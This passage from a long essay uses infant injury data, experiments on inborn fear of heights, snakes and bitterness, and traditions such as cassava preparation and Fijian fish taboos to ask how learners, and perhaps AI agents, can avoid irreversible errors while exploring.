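The record of child deaths therefore shows that the world was not safe for children in general. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous their experiments were, because infection and hunger kill children whether or not they experiment. Kosoy's argument requires only that most individual errors did not spread to the whole species. This is consistent with populations losing nearly half of their children and still lasting for many generations, so the argument can hold even when individuals suffer greatly.

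### What modern injuries have in common

Medicine and sanitation have since prevented many deaths from disease, which makes injuries easier to study separately. In *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years*, Groß, Schauß and colleagues (2026) examined 29,574 cases from a major trauma centre in Vienna between 1993 and 2022. Falls caused 77.9 percent of them, and only 228 cases (0.8 percent) needed surgery.

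Injuries became more common as children became more mobile. Children in their second year accounted for 68.9 percent of the cases, more than twice the share of infants under one. One-year-olds can also reach many more things that cut, and wounds rose from 10.2 percent of cases before the first birthday to 31.5 percent after it, while head injuries fell from 69.9 to 32.2 percent.

The study's counts also make it possible to compare how often different kinds of accident led to an operation.

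| Cause of injury | Cases | Operations | Share needing an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 23,018 | 85 | 0.4 percent |
| Being struck by an object or person, or similar | 2,042 | 18 | 0.9 percent |
| Traffic accidents | about 300 | 4 | 1.3 percent |
| Getting a body part trapped | 925 | 36 | 3.9 percent |

A trapped finger or limb was about ten times as likely to need surgery as an injury from a fall. Doors and furniture usually caused the trapping injuries. A light push on the handle of a heavy door produces a crushing force near the hinge, so a little effort can do serious harm. By contrast, a toddler who falls from standing lands with little energy, because their body is small and close to the ground.

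The worst injuries fit the same pattern. Ruptures of the spleen, liver or aorta occurred only in traffic accidents and other high-energy events, such as falls from the first to fourth floors of a building. A toddler who falls 12 metres from a window lands with about 30 times the energy of a toddler who topples over on the carpet, and more energy than an adult who falls from standing. The toddler is equally inexperienced in both cases, and the difference in energy comes from the height of the building.

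These are hospital records, so they leave out nearly all the harmless falls, which parents do not report. They are also a poor guide to the most serious accidents across a population. Groß and colleagues cite a figure of 13,173 child deaths from injuries in Europe in 2015. That total includes deaths not caused by children's own mistakes, such as when a driver's error kills a child in a car.

In some ways, a toddler's errors are more dangerous around doors, stairs and cars than in an open field, although the same society also has surgeons and window locks. People have been adding stored energy to their surroundings since they began using fire. For most of history, even the worst accident with that energy damaged only one place.

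### Errors that grow or travel

An error does limited damage when its effects fade, but effects that copy themselves may not fade. One infected traveller can lead to thousands of cases, whereas a spilled cup of bleach does not multiply. The total depends on how many people each case infects on average. If that number is 0.5, a single case leads to an average total of two, counting the first. If it is 0.9, the average total is ten. At 2, the tenth round of infection alone has 1,024 cases, and the outbreak keeps growing until there is no one left to infect or people become immune or change their behaviour.

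An outbreak dies out after a small number of cases if each case causes, on average, just under one new case, but it may reach a whole population if that average is just over one. Distance protects people much less from an outbreak than from a burning pan, because the harm starts spreading again wherever it arrives. The same is true of a weed that takes root on a new continent, or a computer program that copies itself.

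Another protection is that people can learn from small errors what larger ones would do, but a tipping point undermines it. When someone leans over the side of a canoe, it tilts and then comes back. If they lean a little further, it tilts a little more. Beyond a certain angle the canoe rolls over, and the earlier successes have only made the paddler bolder. Fishing can be similar when each year's catch seems harmless until too few adult fish remain to replace it.

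Tipping points also limit what anyone can learn from small models. A one-kilogram piece of uranium-235 does not sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, but a bare sphere of about 50 kilograms does. Someone who had handled only small pieces and assumed that a large one would behave the same way would be badly wrong. Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations carry similar risks. This assumption still technically holds if the risk climbs very steeply instead of jumping, but it then offers little help near the threshold.

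Computer networks weaken the protection that distance gives against errors. A faulty instruction can reach machines on every continent within minutes, and machines that run the same software will tend to fail in the same way. Small mistakes also tend to matter more in software than in building a house, because a single wrong character can change everything a program does.

The critic in the discussion with Kosoy had considered this case. When small changes to a system have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, somebody has usually built it that way and maintains it, so at least some people can understand how it behaves. They can also keep backups, and restoring one is about as close to a reset as the real world offers. An operator who wipes a database by mistake may have it back within hours. But a backup restores only what is inside the machine, so it can't make a secret private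 again after thousands of people have read it, or undo the opening of a dam's gates.

Kosoy thought the critic's point about builders might explain how people stay safe even where effects are large and irreversible, but was unsure how to state it precisely or whether it was justified. Builders may understand each part of a system and still fail to foresee what the parts do together. A person or program exploring the system for the first time may not have even the builders' knowledge.

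### Is the world reversible only for weak agents?

Kosoy condensed several of the critic's observations into the assumption that, for the human species, the world is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it. Optimisation power is roughly how strongly an agent steers towards outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely.

The word "effectively" is needed because physics does not allow true reversal. A broken egg stays broken, but a hen fed on grain can lay another, and the grain grew with energy from the sun. As long as the sun supplies usable energy, people can replace much of what they break. Kosoy also allowed for some permanent damage, provided that it stays in one place and there is plenty of space elsewhere.

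A combination lock shows why steering matters. A child randomly turning the dials of a six-digit lock has a one in a million chance of opening it with any given setting, but someone who tries the settings in order, one a second, will open it within twelve days. The rarity of the right combination offers little protection against a methodical search. Similarly, if only one plan in a million would do worldwide harm, ordinary people may never hit on it. An agent that searches through millions of plans for the one that best serves some other purpose might choose the harmful plan without wanting the harm.

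Kosoy suggested measuring optimisation power by how far an agent's behaviour departs from a baseline policy, perhaps also accounting for the computation used. A simple calculation supports the idea. Suppose the baseline, such as how people have usually behaved, leads into a trap with probability ε. If a new agent is at most K times as likely as the baseline to take any given course of action, its chance of entering the trap is at most K × ε. If ε is one in a million and K is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a thousand. Once K reaches a million, the upper limit is 1, so the calculation no longer rules anything out.

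This gives an upper limit, and an agent may be much safer than the limit allows. A vaccination campaign is very different from how people behaved for most of history, and it prevents deaths. Surgeons, firefighters and engineers all apply a great deal of optimisation power to making errors recoverable. So a strong agent is not necessarily dangerous, but it loses the assurance that came from behaving much as others had safely behaved before.

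The assumption can also fail for weak agents. A traveller can carry an infection onto a plane without planning to, and a careless hiker can burn down a forest with one match. Self-replication and tipping points can magnify a small, unskilled action. Humanity may have survived such actions so far because the worst pathogens are rare, or because of immunity or luck, as well as because the people involved were weak.

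Whether an error is reversible also depends on what counts as recovery. If only the species has to recover, an error that killed 99 percent of people would be reversible as long as the survivors could rebuild. The critic would not accept that outcome. Under a stricter standard, far more actions are irreversible, and a baseline that looked safe for the species may look reckless.

Kosoy also sketched how stronger learners might stay safe if they came in a sequence, starting with evolution, then humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups, and perhaps artificial general intelligence. Each learner inherits what the earlier ones found out and applies more optimisation power. The first must rarely fall into traps through its own trials. After it has run for long enough, the second must rarely fall into traps given what the first observed, and so on. Kosoy conceded that this might amount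 to little more than assuming the prior is learnable. The critic doubted that people could fully explore even their present level, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

The sequence also depends on timing, because each learner has to run long enough before a stronger one takes over. An infant's growth roughly follows this order. Infants fall from much lower heights for months before they are strong enough to climb onto a window sill, though for some children in the Vienna cases those months were not enough. No similar process ensures that a civilisation understands a new tool's dangers before the tool becomes powerful.

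## Inborn caution and its limits

A snakebite or a poisonous berry can kill at the first encounter, so nobody can safely learn about such dangers by trial and error. Natural selection can give a species an inborn caution toward them.

Natural selection can make a population wary of snakes without anyone having to work out that snakes are dangerous. Suppose that fearless people ignore snakes, cautious people avoid them, and children inherit the tendency from their parents. In each generation, snakes kill 1 percent of the fearless people before they have children and none of the cautious ones. If the two groups are otherwise equally fertile, the ratio of fearless to cautious people shrinks by 1 percent per generation. Starting from equal numbers, there are two cautious people for every fearless one after about 69 generations, and a thousand after about 690 generations, or roughly 17,000 years.

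Natural selection does not always favor caution. If avoiding snakes also kept people out of good hunting grounds and left them with 2 percent fewer children, fearlessness would spread even though snakes still killed some fearless people.

An animal can inherit a fixed fear or aversion, which works the first time the animal meets the danger. It can also start without a fear but be predisposed to learn it from very little evidence. Or it can inherit a general reluctance to approach anything unfamiliar, harmful or not.

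*Innate ability of goats to sense and avoid ingestion of noxious insects* describes a fixed aversion. Young goats that had never met webworms, a kind of caterpillar, chose between clean leaves and leaves with webworms. Seven of the 14 took their first bite from the leaves with webworms, so they did not recognise the danger in advance. But the goats avoided swallowing the caterpillars without having to learn to.

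### Are infants born afraid of heights?

Falls have killed primates for millions of years, so heights are a good test of whether people inherit fixed fears. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk introduced the "visual cliff", a table whose glass top extends over what looks like a deep drop. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, no chick, lamb or young goat crossed to the deep side, even though the animals were less than 24 hours old. Mice seem to have a similar fear. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), male mice on an open platform began to tremble noticeably at a height of about 10 centimetres, but in the dark their behaviour did not change with height.

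Gibson and Walk found that 92 percent of babies also refused to cross the deep side. But babies must be able to crawl to take this test, so they have already had practice moving around. In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), experience of moving around accounted for wariness of heights among infants of the same age. Infants whose only experience of moving around was in wheeled baby walkers also became wary, while an infant with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness as long as he had no experience of moving by himself.

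The glass causes another problem, because infants can feel that it will hold them. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, used a real drop without glass, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres. The highest drop was taller than the infants. Adults called to the infants from the other side and offered toys and snacks, and an experimenter caught any infant who fell.

Kretch and Adolph tested 16 experienced crawlers and 17 new walkers, all 12 months old, and 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The experienced crawlers refused to crawl over drops that were too high for them. The new walkers repeatedly stepped over the edge, including on half of the trials at 90 centimetres, according to *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016). The experienced walkers would not walk over a risky edge, but often found another way down, such as backing over it feet first. SRCD's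 *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), a press release from the journal's publisher, interprets this as a sign that the edge did not frighten them.

The same infant can avoid a danger in one posture but not in another. Adolph (2000) tested nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap. They avoided gaps that were too wide when sitting, which they had practised for longer, but fell into the same gaps when crawling. *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) describes infants who faced a 36-degree slope several times in a row. They avoided it on their hands and knees but tried to walk down it and fell. A general fear of heights should have stopped them in both postures. Kretch and Adolph conclude that infants learn what their bodies can do in a particular posture.

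Infants also seem to pay little attention to how bad a fall would be. In another experiment by Kretch and Adolph, reported by the British Psychological Society, 37 infants aged 14 months faced bridges of different widths. The infants were wary of narrow bridges, where a fall was more likely, but it made no difference whether the drop was 17 or 71 centimetres, although the height of a fall does much to determine whether it is recoverable.

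Some of what infants learn by crawling may still help them when they walk. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour*, tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a real drop of 75 centimetres, with a harness that stopped any fall within 5 centimetres. Eighteen crawlers (31 percent) and 16 walkers (36 percent) fell. The walkers who fell had, on average, been walking as long as those who did not. But among walkers of the same age, each extra month of crawling was associated with 1.46 times the odds of avoiding a fall. This estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 2.42), so the data are also compatible with no benefit.

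The studies may disagree partly because their methods differed. Kretch and Adolph tested each infant many times and urged them on with snacks, whereas Burnay and colleagues tested each infant once at the drop. But in both studies many infants went over an edge that could have seriously injured them, which would be surprising if people were born with a strong fear of heights.

Burnay and colleagues also let the infants approach a tub of water that was level with the platform. About as many fell in as fell off the dry edge, and the crawlers spent more time reaching into the water than over the drop. Drowning has presumably always been a danger to humans, yet these infants seemed more attracted to the water than afraid of it.

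### Snakes, spiders and flowers

Snakes and spiders are the usual examples of inborn fears. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that evolution has given people a "fear module", a brain system that responds automatically to dangers our ancestors faced and quickly learns to fear them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's preparedness theory of 1971 makes a weaker claim, that people learn such fears easily.

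Infants are the best people to test because they have had little time to learn fears from others. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed 16 six-month-olds pictures matched for size, colour and brightness, and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. The infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 for flowers, but by 0.16 for both snakes and fish. In case seeing snakes had affected the response to fish, the researchers then showed snakes and fish to two separate new groups of 16 infants each. Pupils widened by an average of 0.29 millimetres for snakes and 0.17 for fish, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

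Wide pupils can indicate interest as well as fear, and spiders may have had a larger effect than flowers just because they are animals. Denzer's 2018 commentary on the study, *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, objects that Hoehl and colleagues give no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders threatened early humans. In National Geographic's *Are We Born Fearing Spiders and Snakes?* (2017), the developmental psychologist David Rakison says that neither this study nor any other has shown that the fear is innate. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph's 2019 review of fear in infancy sets a stricter standard, under which a fear response should include a negative emotion and at least one other sign, such as avoidance, and should grow as the threat grows.

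Older children do notice snakes quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren’t Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds searched nine photographs for a particular item and found snakes faster than flowers, frogs or caterpillars. Children who were afraid of snakes were no faster than the others, so their attention to snakes did not depend on fear.

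The best evidence of a readiness to learn comes from monkeys, because researchers can control what a monkey has seen since birth. In a 1984 experiment by Susan Mineka and others, monkeys that did not fear snakes watched their parents react fearfully to them. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six monkeys who watched became afraid of snakes.

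That experiment could not show whether snakes were special, since monkeys might learn to fear anything that frightens their parents. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested this by editing videotapes of monkeys behaving fearfully so that the same behaviour appeared to be a reaction either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. The researchers measured fear by putting food behind the object and recording whether the monkey would reach over it.

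The monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. A second experiment gave the same result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In earlier work, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned about as quickly from flowers as from snakes when the objects signalled food, so the monkeys had not just overlooked the flowers. The experiments were small, but their results are hard to explain without some inborn bias about what to fear.

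Watching others stay calm can weaken the bias. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When they later watched a monkey that was frightened of snakes, they acquired little or no fear.

The evidence from human adults is weaker. In a typical experiment, people get mild electric shocks while looking at pictures of snakes or flowers, and researchers measure how much they sweat. Preparedness theory predicts that once the shocks stop, the response to snakes will take longer to fade than the response to flowers. Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in 2018 and found a statistically significant effect in only 10 of 27 tests.

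Del Giudice reanalysed these results in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* and concluded that the effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiments suggested. It explained about 3.5 percent of the relevant variation in people's responses, or 1.2 percent without the studies from Öhman's group, which had reported the effect first. The typical study had 54 participants, but reliably detecting an effect this small would take roughly 100 to 230. Recent attempts are therefore hard to interpret. A 2018 study with 40 people found the effect, and a 2017 study with 25 did not. Del Giudice thinks preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias.

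Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite a 1989 experiment in which the response to pictures of guns pointing at the viewer also resisted fading. Natural selection has not had time to produce a fear of guns, so adults must be able to acquire such persistent responses from their own experience or culture.

### Poison

Animals connect some pairs of events more easily than others, which *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022) calls "belongingness". In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

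Rats can also connect a taste with an illness that begins more than an hour later. A rat that linked the illness equally to everything it had seen, heard and tasted in that hour would need many more illnesses to find the cause. But taste aversion helps only an animal that survives its first dose. People who have eaten death cap mushrooms often say the mushrooms tasted good. The first symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear, and by then the poison may have done fatal damage.

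An inborn dislike of bitterness can protect people from poison before they swallow any. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that newborns like sweet tastes, which usually signal energy, and dislike bitter ones, which often signal poison. The aversion also affects harmless foods such as broccoli, which people who are especially sensitive to bitterness tend to dislike.

In the valley of ten plants, one of them deadly, the value of such an aversion depends on how well bitterness predicts poison. Suppose three of the plants are bitter, and the forager can reject them after a harmless touch of the tongue. If the deadly plant is among the other seven, eating three of those carries a 3 in 7 chance of death. If bitterness is unrelated to poison, the deadly plant has a 7 in 10 chance of being among those seven, so the overall risk is 30 percent, the same as with no aversion.

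| Chance that the deadly plant is bitter | Risk of death from eating three plants |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 30 percent (bitterness is uninformative) | 30 percent |
| 50 percent | 21 percent |
| 80 percent | 9 percent |

An aversion to bitterness saves lives only where poisonous plants are more likely than harmless ones to be bitter, and it causes deaths where they are less likely to be. A lone forager could not find out which is true without eating a lot of poison. Natural selection can, in effect, test this over thousands of generations, because foragers with a helpful aversion leave more descendants.

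Human infants also seem to be cautious about plants before they taste them. Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn reported in 2014 that infants as young as eight months were more reluctant to touch plants than other objects. This reluctance covers plants in general, so it doesn't help infants distinguish poisonous plants from safe ones. It does give a nearby adult more time to step in, but an infant who hesitates for a few seconds may still put a leaf in their mouth.

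### Dangers that selection cannot record

Natural selection takes time to instill caution about a new danger. If the danger killed 1 percent of careless people in each generation, the ratio of careless to cautious people would fall by only about 6 percent in six generations, which is about how long homes have had electricity. Cook and Mineka note that few people develop a fear of electrical outlets, guns or hammers, although these may be at least as likely as snakes to cause a frightening accident.

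Inborn preferences can also mislead us about new substances. Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many antifreezes, is poisonous and tastes sweet. Some manufacturers therefore add denatonium, an extremely bitter chemical, so that the inborn dislike of bitterness will discourage drinking it. But they can do this only after somebody has found out that the product is poisonous.

People can also have little inborn caution about an ancient danger, as the infants who fell into the water show. Natural selection can spread a fear only if some people happen to inherit it, and the fear may do more harm than good. If adults usually keep infants away from rivers, an inborn fear of water saves fewer lives, so it gives its carriers less of an advantage.

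An event that killed everyone would leave no descendants to inherit a fear of it. Even a disaster that spared a few people would not make their descendants more cautious if it killed bold and cautious people at the same rate. So if people feel no instinctive alarm about an experiment that could end humanity, we can't infer from this whether the experiment is safe.

### What general caution would cost

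A general caution toward the unfamiliar could in principle cover dangers that no ancestor ever met. People have some of this caution. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that reluctance to try new foods is partly heritable. In *The Effect of Threat on Novelty Evoked Amygdala Responses*, volunteers looked at new and repeated pictures of snakes and flowers. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, seemed to respond more to whether a picture was new than to whether it showed a snake.

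Such caution rules out good things as readily as bad ones. A forager who tastes one plant instead of three lowers the risk of death from 30 to 10 percent, but finds at most one food instead of three. By contrast, an aversion to bitterness lowers the risk to 9 percent if four out of five deadly plants are bitter, and the forager can still eat three plants.

Inborn caution could seriously limit what infants learn. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights* suggests that infants benefit from not becoming wary of heights until around nine months, because they explore more when they worry less about the consequences. Adolph and colleagues describe some experienced crawlers who became so reluctant to fall that they avoided slopes they had mastered weeks before.

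The same trade-off applies to a whole civilisation. If each new technology independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, a society that tries a thousand of them has about a 63 percent chance of destroying itself. If the society tries only a hundred, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but it gives up the other 900, including some that might have protected it from other disasters. If it tries all thousand more slowly, the total risk is still about 63 percent, unless it uses the extra time to find out which ones are dangerous.

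Caution also tends to wear off when nothing bad happens. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compared snake experts, firefighters and students, and found that people with more experience of snakes feared them less. Even people who had been bitten were less afraid. This may be partly because people who are terrified of snakes do not choose to work with them. But if harmless encounters do reduce fear, they can mislead a learner in a world like the valley of ten plants, where each safe taste makes the next one more dangerous.

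Finally, a learner has to notice that something is new. To an infant who has just begun to walk, the floor, the edge and the parent on the other side may all be familiar. Only the infant's way of moving is new, so caution about unfamiliar objects won't keep the infant from stepping over the edge.

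## Caregivers, teaching and tradition

An infant who walks over an edge is usually unharmed if an adult is close enough to catch them. The infant can rely on the adult's understanding of the danger. Advice is less reliable because the learner has to follow it. Tradition can pass on warnings from earlier generations, but only about dangers that someone survived and described.

### Childhood as protected time

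Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the developmental psychologist Gopnik (2020) points out that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies take until at least 15. Fathers, grandmothers and other helpers make up the difference. Gopnik argues that this demanding arrangement gives children time to explore before they have to support themselves.

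The argument rests on a trade-off, because a learner often cannot use what it already knows and look for something better at the same time. Exploring early makes sense because the learner knows little and has a long time left to use what it finds. Computer scientists follow a similar schedule in simulated annealing, where a program looking for the best solution first jumps widely among the possibilities, including poor ones, and later makes only small improvements. If it made only small improvements from the start, it might settle on a mediocre solution and miss a much better one that looked quite different. Gopnik suggests that childhood resembles the early phase and adulthood the later one.

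In one experiment, Gopnik's group asked preschoolers and adults to choose blocks to put on a machine. Some blocks earned a reward and others caused a loss, according to a rule that combined two features. For example, black striped blocks caused a loss, but black spotted blocks and white striped blocks earned rewards. After one loss, the adults typically blamed a single feature. They might avoid every black block, and so never discover that the black spotted ones were good. The preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

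The children's extra losses in this game were harmless. If the black striped blocks had been poisonous berries, the adults' policy of avoiding anything similar after one bad experience would have been wiser. The children's approach is better only where something keeps the losses small, and a parent often does this for a young child.

Young animals may even become bolder when a parent is there. Gopnik describes experiments in which adult rats avoided a cue that led to an electric shock, but young rats approached it, especially when their mother was present. A later study found a similar effect of a parent's presence on preschool children. Gopnik sees this as evidence that care makes exploration possible. But a young rat depends on its mother for milk and must stay near her, so it might be drawn to whatever it meets in her company, even if it hurts. The behaviour would then help the rat stay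 close to its mother, whether or not it learned anything.

If supervision makes children bolder, it protects them only when the supervisor prevents more accidents than the extra boldness adds. Suppose a child tries three times as many dangerous things when a parent is in the room. If the parent prevents 90 percent of the resulting accidents, the child has 70 percent fewer accidents than when alone. If the parent prevents only half, the child has 50 percent more.

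Gopnik acknowledges that long childhoods might instead be a by-product of larger brains or longer lives, or might mainly give children time to learn their elders' skills. Childhood was also far from fully protected for most of history, since nearly half of the children in the populations that Volk and Atkinson examined died before puberty.

### Advice at the edge of a drop

Parents cannot always be within reach, so they also call out warnings. In an experiment on the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with an apparent drop beneath it, mothers on the far side made either a happy or a fearful face. Among 12-month-olds, 74 percent crossed when their mother looked happy and none crossed when she looked afraid. But Karasik and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 infants in the fearful condition went past the edge before retreating, so they would have fallen without the glass.

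Karasik and colleagues therefore used a real drop, with an experimenter ready to catch the infants. They tested 11 experienced crawlers and 10 new walkers, all aged 12 months, and 9 experienced walkers aged 18 months. They first found the greatest height each infant could usually manage, which averaged 12 centimetres for the crawlers, 5 for the new walkers and 16 for the experienced walkers. Mothers then either encouraged or discouraged their infants at that height, at 6 centimetres above and below it, and at 1 and 90 centimetres. The researchers told the mothers to disregard the height, so some of the advice was wrong.

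The experienced walkers followed their mothers' advice only at the drop they could barely manage. They walked down the smallest drop even when their mothers told them to stop, and rarely walked over the dangerous ones even when their mothers called them. The crawlers also used the advice at the lower height that was safe for them. Both groups had enough experience to ignore bad advice when they could see for themselves whether a drop was safe.

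The new walkers most needed help but used it less well. At the drop 6 centimetres beyond their ability, they tried to walk on 55 percent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64 percent when their mothers discouraged them, not a reliable difference. At 90 centimetres, a drop taller than the infants themselves, discouragement reduced their attempts from 45 to 30 percent. These percentages come from only ten infants, with one or two trials for each combination of height and message.

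The new walkers had noticed the warnings, since infants in all three groups waited almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the new walkers did not realise they didn't know what to do. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, 18-month-olds in slippery shoes began to rely on their mothers' advice even on gentle slopes, apparently because they could tell that walking had become uncertain.

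An algorithm that has to ask a mentor for help could fail in the same way. These mothers gave advice without being asked, but it still often failed, and the experimenter's arms protected the new walkers more reliably.

Other studies of parental warnings have also had mixed results. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* reviews 23 experiments on whether infants become warier of something new when a parent seems afraid of it. The parent's fear made infants avoid the new thing in 11 of the 21 experiments that measured avoidance, and made them more fearful or upset in 6 of the 17 that measured fear.

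### Cassava and nardoo

A tradition can protect people from dangers that none of them understands, including those a parent could not recognise and warn a child about. Researchers call a practice causally opaque when it works but its users cannot say why. According to the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich uses cassava to introduce this idea in *The Secret of Our Success*.

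Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root and the world's fourth most important staple crop. Wooding and Peña (2024) write in *Cassava* that people domesticated it about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to make people ill soon after a meal. Smaller amounts, eaten over years, can cause goitre, a swelling of the neck, or damage the nervous system.

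Tukanoan women in the north-western Amazon spend about a quarter of their day removing the poison. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for a few days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage until almost none was left.

The early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so their benefits are obvious. But Henrich argues that a cook who skipped the long wait would notice no ill effects for years, and would then have little reason to suspect the bread. He concludes that people keep up such practices because natural selection has made them inclined to trust tradition over their own judgement.

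In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King learned only part of a tradition for preparing food. They were stranded at Cooper Creek, in the Australian desert, after crossing the continent and returning. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and bread made from nardoo, a small fern with hard, pea-shaped spore cases. The explorers had eaten the finished bread but had not seen the early stages of its preparation, and Wills at first looked for a nardoo tree. Philip Clarke tells the story in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023).

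On 17 May they found nardoo and believed they were saved. They took a grinding stone from an empty shelter and lived largely on nardoo they pounded themselves. But nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of thiamine, or vitamin B1. By 29 June Wills was close to death, although nardoo satisfied his appetite. He wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness. Two weeks earlier he had wondered whether eating less of it would help, but he could not have known about thiamine, which chemists did not isolate until 1926.

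Burke and Wills both died. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes their deaths to malnutrition made worse by beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of thiamine. They were already exhausted and short of food when they found nardoo, so it was not the only cause. King joined a Yandruwandha band, whose women gave him nardoo they had prepared, and he lived until a rescue party arrived in September. He had lasting nerve damage and died at 33.

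It is less clear which step made the Yandruwandha's nardoo safe. Clarke describes pounding, rinsing and baking. Edwin Welch, the rescue party's surveyor, described people sprinkling water on the flour as they ground it and eating the paste raw. Anyone who copied only the pounding, the most conspicuous step, would have left out the water. The explorers might have learned the whole method if they had stayed with the people who knew it, but Burke had once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver.

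### Forbidden fish in Fiji

The cassava and nardoo cases show that a tradition can remove a poison, but they give little evidence of how much illness it prevents. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, tried to measure this in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic organisms and build up along the food chain. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent had had fish poisoning at least once. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk.

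More than 87 percent of the women said that moray eels, barracuda, rock cod, sharks and sea turtles were taboo during pregnancy. Turtles and moray eels are prized foods there, and most of these animals carry too little poison to make anyone ill. Henrich and Henrich used 75 women's recollections of 269 pregnancies to calculate how often the women had suffered fish poisoning at different times in their lives.

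| Period | Chance of fish poisoning per year | Reduction compared with the rest of adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 percent | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 4.3 percent | 39 percent |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 percent | 31 percent |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 percent | 61 percent |

The last 28 weeks give a fairer picture of the taboos, because many women feel sick in early pregnancy and avoid all fish.

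Judging by these rates, a woman would also have had trouble discovering the rule from her own experience. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Over that time, they would have had about 0.52 poisonings each at the ordinary rate and about 0.24 at the observed rates. The taboos would therefore spare roughly one woman in four a single illness. A woman who ignored them would quite likely notice nothing wrong, although the difference matters across a population.

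Most women had learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, respected older women known for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned their own experience, and all of them had also learned from other people.

Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the taboos may not explain the lower rates, since women's behaviour can change in other ways during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Almost everyone followed the main taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who did not. Memories of illnesses years earlier may also be unreliable. But the taboos do cover the most dangerous species, and the rate fell furthest during breastfeeding, when women need more food and reported craving fish.

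Some of the women also avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. These women agreed with the majority about the other foods 87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the rest. Henrich and Henrich suggest that they had received unclear instructions and extended the ban on moray eels to a similar-looking animal. Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm relies on this kind of local generalization. It failed here, but the mistake did the women little harm as long as they had other food.

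### Copying steps that do nothing

People can pass on a practice they don't understand only if learners copy steps whose purpose they cannot see. Children often copy even plainly useless steps, which psychologists call overimitation. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used the stick to take the reward out through the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When the box was transparent and they could see that the first step had no effect, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children still copied it.

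The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that chimpanzees and children aged two and a half perform similarly on many mental tests, but that the children are much better at learning by copying. The chimpanzees' approach would be dangerous with cassava, whose poison nobody can see, although it looks more intelligent with a transparent box.

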